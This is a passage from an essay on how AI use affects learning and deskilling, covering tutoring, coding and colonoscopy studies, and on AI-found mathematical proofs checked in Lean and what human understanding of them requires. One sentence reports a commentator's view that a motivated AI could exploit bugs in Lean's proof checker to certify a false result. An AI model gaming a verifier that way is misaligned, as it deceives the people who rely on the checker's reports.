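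Research on AI at work allows a rough version of this comparison. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) review studies of call centres, consulting, legal work and writing, and report that less experienced and less skilled workers usually gain the most from AI. This is what you would expect if the tool supplies skill, although experienced workers also have less room to improve. They mention one exception, a study in which GPT-4 gave business advice to small business owners in Kenya. The advice helped owners who were already doing well and made results worse for those doing badly. Owners seem to have needed some business sense to use it.

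### The abacus and the computer

Pritchard makes a related distinction between tools that help teach a skill and tools that are part of the skill. A child who learns arithmetic on an abacus can still do sums without it, but a student who learns computer skills will always need a computer. In *The pedagogical risks of generative AI*, Carrigan (2026) takes the contrast from a paper by the philosopher Hadeel Naeem and applies it to chatbots. A student who asks a chatbot to attack her view practises answering objections, which she can go on doing without it, but a student who has it plan every essay may never learn to plan one.

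The device doesn't determine whether depending on it is bad. Carrigan gives two examples from his own education. He scraped a pass in statistics by learning from online tutorials which buttons to press in a statistics program, and he regards that as a bad form of dependence. He became a fluent writer through blogging, which also depends on computers, but that dependence doesn't trouble him because he came to understand and care about what he was doing.

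In *Agentivism*, Yan and Gašević (2026) propose that someone working with AI has learned something if they can later explain, adapt or apply it with less help than they had at first. This criterion works well for arithmetic, but it would be silly to test computer skills by taking away the computer. A teacher therefore has to decide what skill she is teaching before she can choose a test. She should close the chatbot to test whether students can explain the seasons, but leave it open and watch what they ask if she is teaching them to use it to find out about unfamiliar planets.

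### Better with the tool, worse without it

Experiments on AI and skill can have three different findings: that people do better while they have the tool, that they learn less of something new, and that they lose a skill they already had. News reports often present the experiments as one finding, that AI makes people stupid. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for novices who never become good at something, and "deskilling" for experts who get worse.

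A field experiment in a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), produced both of the first two findings. It involved nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute sessions, pupils practised mathematics with textbooks alone, with a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT ("GPT Base"), or with a version that gave hints instead of answers ("GPT Tutor"). All the pupils then worked without AI.

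During practice, grades were 48 percent higher with GPT Base than with textbooks alone and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor, so if pupils with textbooks had averaged 30 out of 100, the other two groups would have averaged about 44 and 68. Once the AI was taken away, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had it, which would turn a mark of 50 into about 41. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, and its pupils scored roughly the same as those who had used only textbooks. But their practice grades had been more than twice as high, so those grades were almost no guide to how much they had learned.

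Shen and Tamkin found less learning with AI among people who already knew how to program. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a package of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half got an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

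The programmers who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 0.74, so roughly three quarters of the people without AI scored higher than the average person with it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing so.

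The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program and nobody with it did. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because the others struggled with Python programming details unrelated to Trio. The researchers added hints about those details for the main study.

Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the programmers as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the result isn't confined to beginners. However, it comes from one software package, a session of about an hour and a quiz taken straight afterwards. The researchers also told people to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them a strong incentive to let the assistant do the work. Many companies create similar incentives, but a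 person who learns something for its own sake might behave differently.

Other studies that Shen and Tamkin cite found similar results. In one, people wrote better posts and emails with AI but were no better at the next task they did alone. In another, AI let consultants without technical training do data analysis that they couldn't do once it was gone, and the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

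It's harder to tell whether this is happening on a large scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. It points out that records of AI use show people applying the skills they have but reveal little about the ones they are forming, while experiments measure learning but only in small groups. The largest dataset so far is worrying, however. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that prompts people to reflect on their AI use, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million exercises done over ten years on an online tutoring system. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can answer, and they later did worse on supervised questions. The analysis compares periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes in those years could explain part of the difference.

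### Which uses of AI preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted 24 of them by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
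| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top half of the table averaged 69 percent, about the same as programmers without AI, and the twelve in the bottom half averaged 33 percent. These averages weight each row by its number of people. The people who had the assistant find and fix their errors were the slowest and learned the least. The two people at the top of the table had the assistant write the code first, as did the four who delegated everything, and differed only in asking questions afterwards.

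These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, and might have scored well anyway. The Turkish experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers decided which pupils got the tutor that gave hints, but it doesn't show which safeguard made the difference. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university where several of the researchers work, reports that GPT Tutor also included input from teachers.

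AI can help people learn more than they would with no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of 274 people, those who saw hints written by ChatGPT on mathematics problems improved by 17 percent, against 1.85 percent for those with no hints. Hints written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains, but the difference could have been due to chance. Participants read fixed hints and could not ask a chatbot to finish the problem, which may be why they avoided what happened to the pupils with GPT Base.

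Newer models alone may not fix the problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found no significant difference in learning between model versions, platforms or subjects. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a 2025 Microsoft review of the evidence, attributes the risk to students using general-purpose chatbots without scaffolding. A more capable chatbot with the same open text box will write the whole answer just as readily and is more likely to get it right, so students have even less to do.

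### The essay experiment

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of AI and thinking, but it involved only 54 people. In three sessions over several months, 18 of them wrote essays with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG) and measured how strongly the signals at different electrodes were linked. They reported the weakest links in the ChatGPT group and called the effect "cognitive debt". Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided still showed effects of their earlier ChatGPT use.

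In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise many problems with the original paper. They calculate that its design needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The paper doesn't make clear how it corrected for the very large number of comparisons between electrodes, any of which could look significant by chance. In the paper, a "significant" connection was one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them didn't necessarily have a less active brain. Weaker connections could also reflect lower motivation or a different strategy. The results and discussion sections also give the better quoting score in the fourth session to different groups, and that was the only session that could show a lasting effect.

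One result holds up against most of these criticisms. Education Week (2025) reports that 83 percent of the ChatGPT group (15 of 18 people) couldn't quote from their own essays, against 11 percent (2 of 18) in each of the other groups. That gap is too wide to blame on the small sample. But people seldom remember sentences they didn't write, and Stanković and colleagues doubt that quoting one sentence shows much about learning. The researchers who ran the study also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better measure, but didn't report the answers. The search engine group could quote from their essays as often as the group with no tools, which doesn't fit well with the idea that handing any work to a tool builds up a cognitive debt.

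The study is therefore decent evidence that people who have a chatbot write an essay take in less of it, but poor evidence that their brains had changed by the time they wrote alone.

### Losing a skill

The Turkish pupils and the programmers were learning something new. To find deskilling, researchers have to measure people who were already good at something. The best attempts come from medicine, but they involve image-recognition systems rather than generative AI, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy.

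*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the date of the appointment determined whether it was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

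The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The later patients were slightly younger, and older people have more adenomas, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software, so a seasonal effect or a change in the kinds of patient could also explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes this criticism and reports that its search found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

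Even if the software caused the fall, it may not have damaged the doctors' skill. Scientific American quotes Budzyń and colleagues as suggesting that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. In Sosa's terms, that is a change in their shape. A doctor who has the software on Monday may look less carefully without it on Tuesday, and could recover as soon as she knows it isn't coming back.

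A Norwegian trial came close to testing this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before the AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. The six experienced doctors' rates stayed about the same, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent.

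The AI helped the novices while they had it and left them neither better nor worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. The trial has weaknesses. Some novices did very few examinations in the last phase, and the experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software arrived. An editorial on that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but ordinary practice over three years could hide a loss of skill.

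The clearest example of lost skill comes from an automated accounting system that did not use AI. Scientific American describes 2018 research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants whose firm had used the system for more than a decade. Once it was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Handing over a whole task for ten years is very different from using software on some days for three months, and hardly anyone has used a chatbot for ten years. None of the chatbot experiments tracked an established skill over a long period, so the evidence that generative AI makes people learn less is much stronger than the evidence that it makes experts less skilled.

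### How well people judge themselves

People might guard against all of this if they could tell when it was happening, and some partly can. Shen and Tamkin's programmers who worked without AI rated their own learning higher than those who used it, and they had learned more. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of how AI affects junior software developers, most participants said that learning through AI was shallower. One said "it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". The Turkish pupils who had used GPT Base did worse on the final test than the others but didn't think they had.

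People also misjudge how well they do *with* the tool. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. They got about three more right than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four. Those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is harder to dismiss.

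These results fit together if people can tell they aren't learning much but can't tell how good the work is. Someone who has pasted in code knows she didn't write it, but to judge whether it is any good she needs the skill she skipped learning.

### Judging people with the tools they will have

Some people think that none of this should count against AI users, because competence should mean competence under the conditions a person will work in. A driving test, for example, takes place on a road, in a car with headlights and mirrors. A quiz that bans AI measures performance in a situation people may seldom face again. If the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment will always have an assistant, their lower scores may not matter.

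Pritchard resists a version of this argument, which holds that if all that matters in education is acquiring knowledge, and technology supplies it more easily, then schools should teach pupils to use the technology instead of training their unaided abilities. He replies that education also aims at understanding, and that students should take "cognitive ownership" of their work. *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education* also considers the opposite view, that education should improve unaided abilities, with technology only in a supporting role. Taken strictly, that view would count against pen and paper, and Carrigan jokes that it would end in a permanent oral exam.

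Carrigan's objection is more practical. It is hard to predict which AI tools a person will have, because a few firms sell the leading chatbots and can change, price or withdraw them. Nobody owns the alphabet, and no single company can withdraw books or computers. He worries about students becoming dependent for life on services they can't count on. This is a reason to keep some unaided skill in reserve, and how much depends on what happens when the tool is missing. Ana can wait an hour to explain the seasons, but an endoscopist whose software is off still has a patient to examine.

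Better access would weaken Carrigan's objection. The argument from checking would remain even if the chatbot never went down:

1. AI systems make mistakes, and people who rely on them need to catch the serious ones.
2. To catch a mistake, a person needs to be able to tell good work from bad in that subject.
3. She can't get that ability from the system she is checking, because it may be wrong in the same way again.
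4. So some skill that doesn't depend on the system remains necessary.
5. People who hand the work to AI tend not to develop that skill.
6. So relying on AI undermines the ability that makes it safe to rely on.

Shen and Tamkin built their quiz around this argument. It tests finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts because people who supervise AI-written code need those skills. Although the researchers worry about lost skill, they don't want to preserve every skill. They left out writing code from scratch, partly because people can quickly fix small mistakes in it by searching or asking an AI.

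The second premise is too general, because people still need skill to catch mistakes that aren't obvious. Cardiff University's *Digital technology and cognitive scaffolding* observes that people in the 20th century remembered phone numbers better than people do now, because it was hard to get by otherwise. Losing that skill did little harm, since a wrong number is obvious as soon as a stranger answers. A program that crashes is also obviously wrong to anyone. But nothing alerts a doctor to a missed adenoma, or a programmer to a bug that will make a working program fail on a leap day a year later.

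The third premise requires only independence from one system, not the ability to work without any tools. A programmer can write and run tests, and a second AI system from another company might catch what the first one missed. These checks help, but somebody has to decide what to test, and two systems trained on largely the same text may make the same errors.

Checking AI's answers becomes harder to do well as AI improves. This complicates the usual reply to the argument, which is that better AI will leave fewer errors to catch. In an invented example, an AI system answers 1,000 tax questions. A skilled adviser catches 80 percent of its wrong answers but replaces 2 percent of its right ones with mistakes. A weaker adviser catches 40 percent of the wrong answers and replaces 5 percent of the right ones with mistakes.

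| Who checks | Wrong answers left if the AI makes 50 mistakes | Wrong answers left if it makes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 10 |
| The skilled adviser | 29 | about 22 |
| The weaker adviser | about 78 | about 56 |

The weaker adviser makes the results worse in both cases. The skilled one improves the first system's results but worsens the second's, unless she can learn to overrule fewer than 8 of its 990 right answers. So better AI reduces the number of people worth employing as checkers and raises the skill they need.

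A defender of judging people with their tools can accept this and conclude that most people should stop checking and trust the system. For many purposes that is probably right. But someone had to know the right answers independently to count 10 mistakes in 1,000, and someone has to count again when the tax law changes. The argument from checking therefore shows that some people need skill that doesn't come from the AI, but not that every user does. Ana can rely on a chatbot about the seasons as long as there are astronomers who can check its answers independently.

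The fifth premise then matters most for future checkers, and Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that they learn to find errors largely by making and fixing their own. A firm that wants skilled reviewers in ten years may have to let some beginners work slowly now, or at least require them to ask the questions that the best scorers asked. Hospitals can do something similar by switching off the detection software for part of the week and tracking what each doctor finds on those days. This would reveal a decline early, whether in the doctors' skill or only in their attention.

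## Theorems proved by AI and the mathematicians who study them

People need skill of their own to catch an AI system's mistakes in medicine or tax law. In mathematics, a program can do much of that work, because checking a proof line by line doesn't require understanding its purpose. People can therefore learn that a theorem is true when nobody understands why. This has happened many times in 2026, but philosophers were already arguing about the issue in the 1970s.

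### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he could colour a map of England's counties with four colours so that no two neighbours matched, and wondered whether four were enough for every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. None of these can occur in the smallest five-colour map, because a map that contains one can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. So no map needs five colours. A computer spent more than a thousand hours checking the arrangements, far more work than anyone could do by hand.

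In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted this result had changed the concept of proof. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. A proof is something that a mathematician can survey, meaning read through and check in full.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's argument.
3. So, by the old concept, Appel and Haken haven't given a proof.
4. Mathematicians say that they have.
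5. So mathematicians have changed the concept.

He added that people believe the computer's part because the machine is reliable and repeated runs agree, which is the sort of reason they have for believing a laboratory result.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. Teller argued that mathematicians want to survey a proof so that they can find mistakes, and that a computer only gives them another way to do that. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and that trusting a calculation had always involved some evidence from experience.

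Teller's reply seems right to me only if something can be a proof before anyone can check it, and I think it can. If an archaeologist dug up a correct argument in a script that nobody could read, we would say she had found a proof that nobody could check yet. Tymoczko could answer that people could read the script in principle, but people who lived long enough could also read through the computer's work.

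### What Lean checks

In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt about the computer's part in proving the four color theorem by checking the whole proof with Coq, a program that verifies every logical step. Most mathematicians who check proofs this way now use Lean.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you define an even number as twice some whole number, state the claim and supply the steps. One number is twice *a* and the other is twice *b*, so their sum is twice (*a* + *b*). A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, a few axioms or earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

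Lean's kernel applies the same rules no matter who or what wrote the proof, so the reliability of the source is nearly irrelevant. A chatbot that gets a proof wrong 99 times out of 100 can still give people knowledge of a theorem if Lean accepts the hundredth attempt.

Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because −1 isn't a natural number and subtraction has to return one. Someone who forgets this could correctly prove a claim they didn't intend. So a person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, although they can skip the proof.

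A Lean file can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to show that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way of describing every patch of it with complex numbers. Mathematicians had been looking for one since 1947. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then formally proved a version of the statement. In *Transformation*, a dispatch for Quanta Magazine, Konstantin Kakaes quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid on the result. Abouzaid says the formal proof makes people confident about the statement, but the work of digesting Alpöge's nearly 100-page paper and connecting it to the formal proof has "just begun".

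The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's weak points to prove something false, but he sees no sign that this is happening. By then, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that came without Lean files, but none that came with them.

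His post is about the largest example so far. In November 2026 Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which among other things limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take more than sixteen years. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this will probably take years.

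### Thurston on what proofs are for

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medalist William Thurston argued that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do it. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result.

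Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistake. As a young man he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some were advising students to stay away because he was cleaning it out. Thurston thought there was still plenty to do, but he had given his colleagues theorems without the way of thinking that produced them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining, and that subject grew.

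Twenty-five Fields medallists made a similar complaint about AI companies in September 2026. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. It warns that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) makes the point more sharply, calling human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs its residue.

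### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that take, for example, three numbers and return three others, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can always be undone, so two different inputs never give the same output.

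On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a map that breaks the rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, it turns *x*, *y* and *z* into:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
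- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient reader can check the three outputs by hand, and an undergraduate can check the determinant. So nobody needs to trust Fable, or even Lean, to know that the conjecture is false.

But going through every step doesn't show why such a map exists. A day later Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), in which he says the map looks like "a massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, but each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

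Other people had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with as few unexplained coincidences as he could. The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example, (*t* − 1)(*t*² − 5*t* + 6), (*t* − 2)(*t*² − 4*t* + 3) and (*t* − 3)(*t*² − 3*t* + 2) all equal *t*³ − 6*t*² + 11*t* − 6. Three inputs share this output because the cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial.

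It also explains why the map can be undone locally. Tao requires the linear polynomial and the quadratic to have no common root. If you change a cubic slightly, its roots move only slightly, so you can still tell which root belonged to the linear polynomial. Different inputs that are close together therefore give different outputs.

The remaining step is to show that three ordinary numbers can label the pairs of polynomials. Tao first has to cut the problem down to three dimensions. There are essentially three ways to do this, and the labelling works for one of them. He proves this by calculation and says he doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They could explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the map, but not the numbers in front of them.

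So anyone who does the algebra knows the result. Tao understands most of why it is true, can explain that much to others and can point to the step he doesn't understand. A student who has only checked the arithmetic is more like Ana in version B, since the student couldn't say why there are three matching inputs rather than two. But unlike Ana, the student has checked the claim instead of taking the chatbot's word for it.

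### The cheapest network

Suppose you want to connect a hundred towns by road as cheaply as possible, and you know what each road would cost. The cheapest set of roads that joins them all is called a minimum spanning tree. You can find it by going through the roads from cheapest to most expensive and building each one unless it would complete a loop. But sorting the roads takes time, and computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They had one that made random choices, but their best method without randomness missed the target by a factor that stays below five for any network that could ever exist.

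On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method with no randomness and no extra factor. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was a version of OpenAI's Astra. The three researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

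Simplifying an argument is good evidence of understanding it. To shorten a proof safely, you have to know what each part does and what would go wrong without it, which is close to the abilities that Hills lists. Khanna and his co-authors also put their names on the paper, so readers can question them and hold them responsible for it. They know the result, very probably understand it and can explain it, although they didn't think of it. Before the end of the month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper about finding shortest routes, had cited theirs.

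This is version C of Ana's example. Khanna, Putterman and Song were already researchers in the subject, so their case doesn't show that a beginner could have got as far by tidying up the same text.

### The Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture is about a long list of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknown numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around as on a clock face. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even when some set of values is guaranteed to make 99 percent of the equations true, finding values that make just 1 percent true is, in general, as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody expects a fast method. If he is right, the standard approximate methods for many practical optimisation problems are about as good as fast methods can be.

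On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof, with a Lean file, of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on since about 2009. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans appear to have understood almost none of the released proofs. He quotes text messages in which Moshkovitz said that the paper felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and that nobody could read it without AI help. Many citations were irrelevant. She asked Astra what one component was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

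That evening people knew that the conjecture was true, but nobody understood why. This is unusual even compared with version A, where Ana may not have read her page about the seasons but plenty of people understand the tilt. Here no member of the community understood the proof, so even philosophers who think a group can understand more than its members would have had little reason to say that the community understood it.

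Moshkovitz spent the next few weeks on the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and Astra. Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that by the end of October she probably understood it as well as anyone. On 4 November she lectured on it for three hours to nearly 200 people, in person and online.

Her account of the lecture shows how her understanding had changed. In October she had called the central construction, a new kind of code, "alien craziness". By November she described it as the well-known Hadamard code with a noise test added. She could say exactly where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code avoids the problem, and she had picked out smaller tricks that might be useful elsewhere. She couldn't have learned this from the Lean file. She didn't have time to present the soundness analysis, which shows that hopeless puzzles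 stay hopeless, so most of her audience presumably left knowing the theorem and understanding some of the proof.

Aaronson was in a similar position with a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. A company called Physical Superintelligence proved it using a Claude model. Aaronson wrote that he was "no longer an expert" on it. He said he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean file and human experts had gone over and understood it.

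### Whether "knowing a theorem" has changed

One could argue from these cases that knowing a theorem now means trusting a checker. It used to mean going through a proof yourself or relying on people who had. Nobody has gone through 17.4 million lines of Lean, yet mathematicians treat the Riemann hypothesis as settled. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) goes further and presumes that any proof that comes directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, which means relying on the companies' track record.

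The trouble with this argument is that the situation it describes predates generative AI. Mathematicians said that they knew the four-colour theorem in 1976, although nobody could go through the computer's part of the proof. Most people who know Fermat's Last Theorem have never read Andrew Wiles's proof. They trust that experts have, and those experts relied on published results that they hadn't all checked. When only Lean has checked a theorem, that trust ultimately rests on a program instead of a person. If a thermometer can give people knowledge, a program that accepts only valid steps surely can.

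A Lean file may even be a better basis for accepting a theorem than ordinary journal review. An influential 1996 paper claimed that the six-dimensional sphere couldn't have a complex structure. Mathematicians now think the paper is wrong, and it took them three decades to find out. Aaronson says that a Lean file certifies a proof to a level well beyond what journals normally ask for. Editors haven't required one for human proofs. Doing so would raise the standard for accepting a theorem, but it wouldn't change what a theorem is.

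Lean has also made part of an argument by the philosopher Schliesser out of date. In March, in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), he took up Tao's complaint that AI reaches an answer without the journey, so people don't learn what they would have learned on the way. Schliesser concluded that truth trades off against informativeness, and that AI answers are fragile because a very skilled person has to check each one. Lean now does most of the checking for correctness, but it doesn't make the answers more informative.

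### Whether "understanding a theorem" has changed

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the Fields medallists' objections to age badly. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, changes over time. He cites computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He says experts have always used theorems they hadn't digested, so building on machine-checked ones adds to their tools.

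Nguyen's examples support a weaker conclusion than he draws. They show that mathematicians can work without understanding everything they use, and that they choose what to understand. None of the examples describes someone who counts as understanding a proof because it passed a check. He also says that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, which would be unnecessary if the standard for understanding had dropped.

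How mathematicians talked in 2026 suggests the same conclusion. Aaronson believed the proof of his own conjecture but said he hadn't understood it. Tao, who had proved every step of his explanation, said he still lacked a satisfactory account of one step. Neither needed a new sense of "understand" to say this. When people did understand an AI result, they showed it in familiar ways. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks.

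The declaration says that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights. On 7 October there were 372 solutions, but hardly anyone had any new insight. Solutions are now weaker evidence of understanding, for the same reason that essays are.

People may also understand less if they only study proofs that AI has already found. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people reach a deep understanding only by exploring and reconstructing ideas for themselves. They can do that by digesting a proof or by trying to find one, even if they fail.

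A solved problem can still teach someone who works on it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, starting with cubes. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and eventually saw that the process always ends in a constant, which is 6 for cubes and *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 for *n*th powers. He didn't prove the theorem, but he learned a lot. He didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than two hundred years earlier, and it may be harder to find the motivation to work on a problem when the answer is a click away.

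### Who gets the credit

If machines find proofs and people digest them, you might expect credit to shift to the people who digest them, and there are some signs of this. Khanna, Putterman and Song published under their own names a result whose main ideas they attributed to AI, and Moshkovitz drew a large audience by explaining a proof she hadn't found.

For the most part, though, mathematicians still reward discovery. Cohn says that they give less credit for following up or polishing a result, even to someone who understands it better than its discoverer, and that this is one reason working through AI proofs is unpleasant. He expects the norm to change, perhaps quickly. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no credit, expository work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Being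 first still counts too. As rumours of the Unique Games proof spread, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

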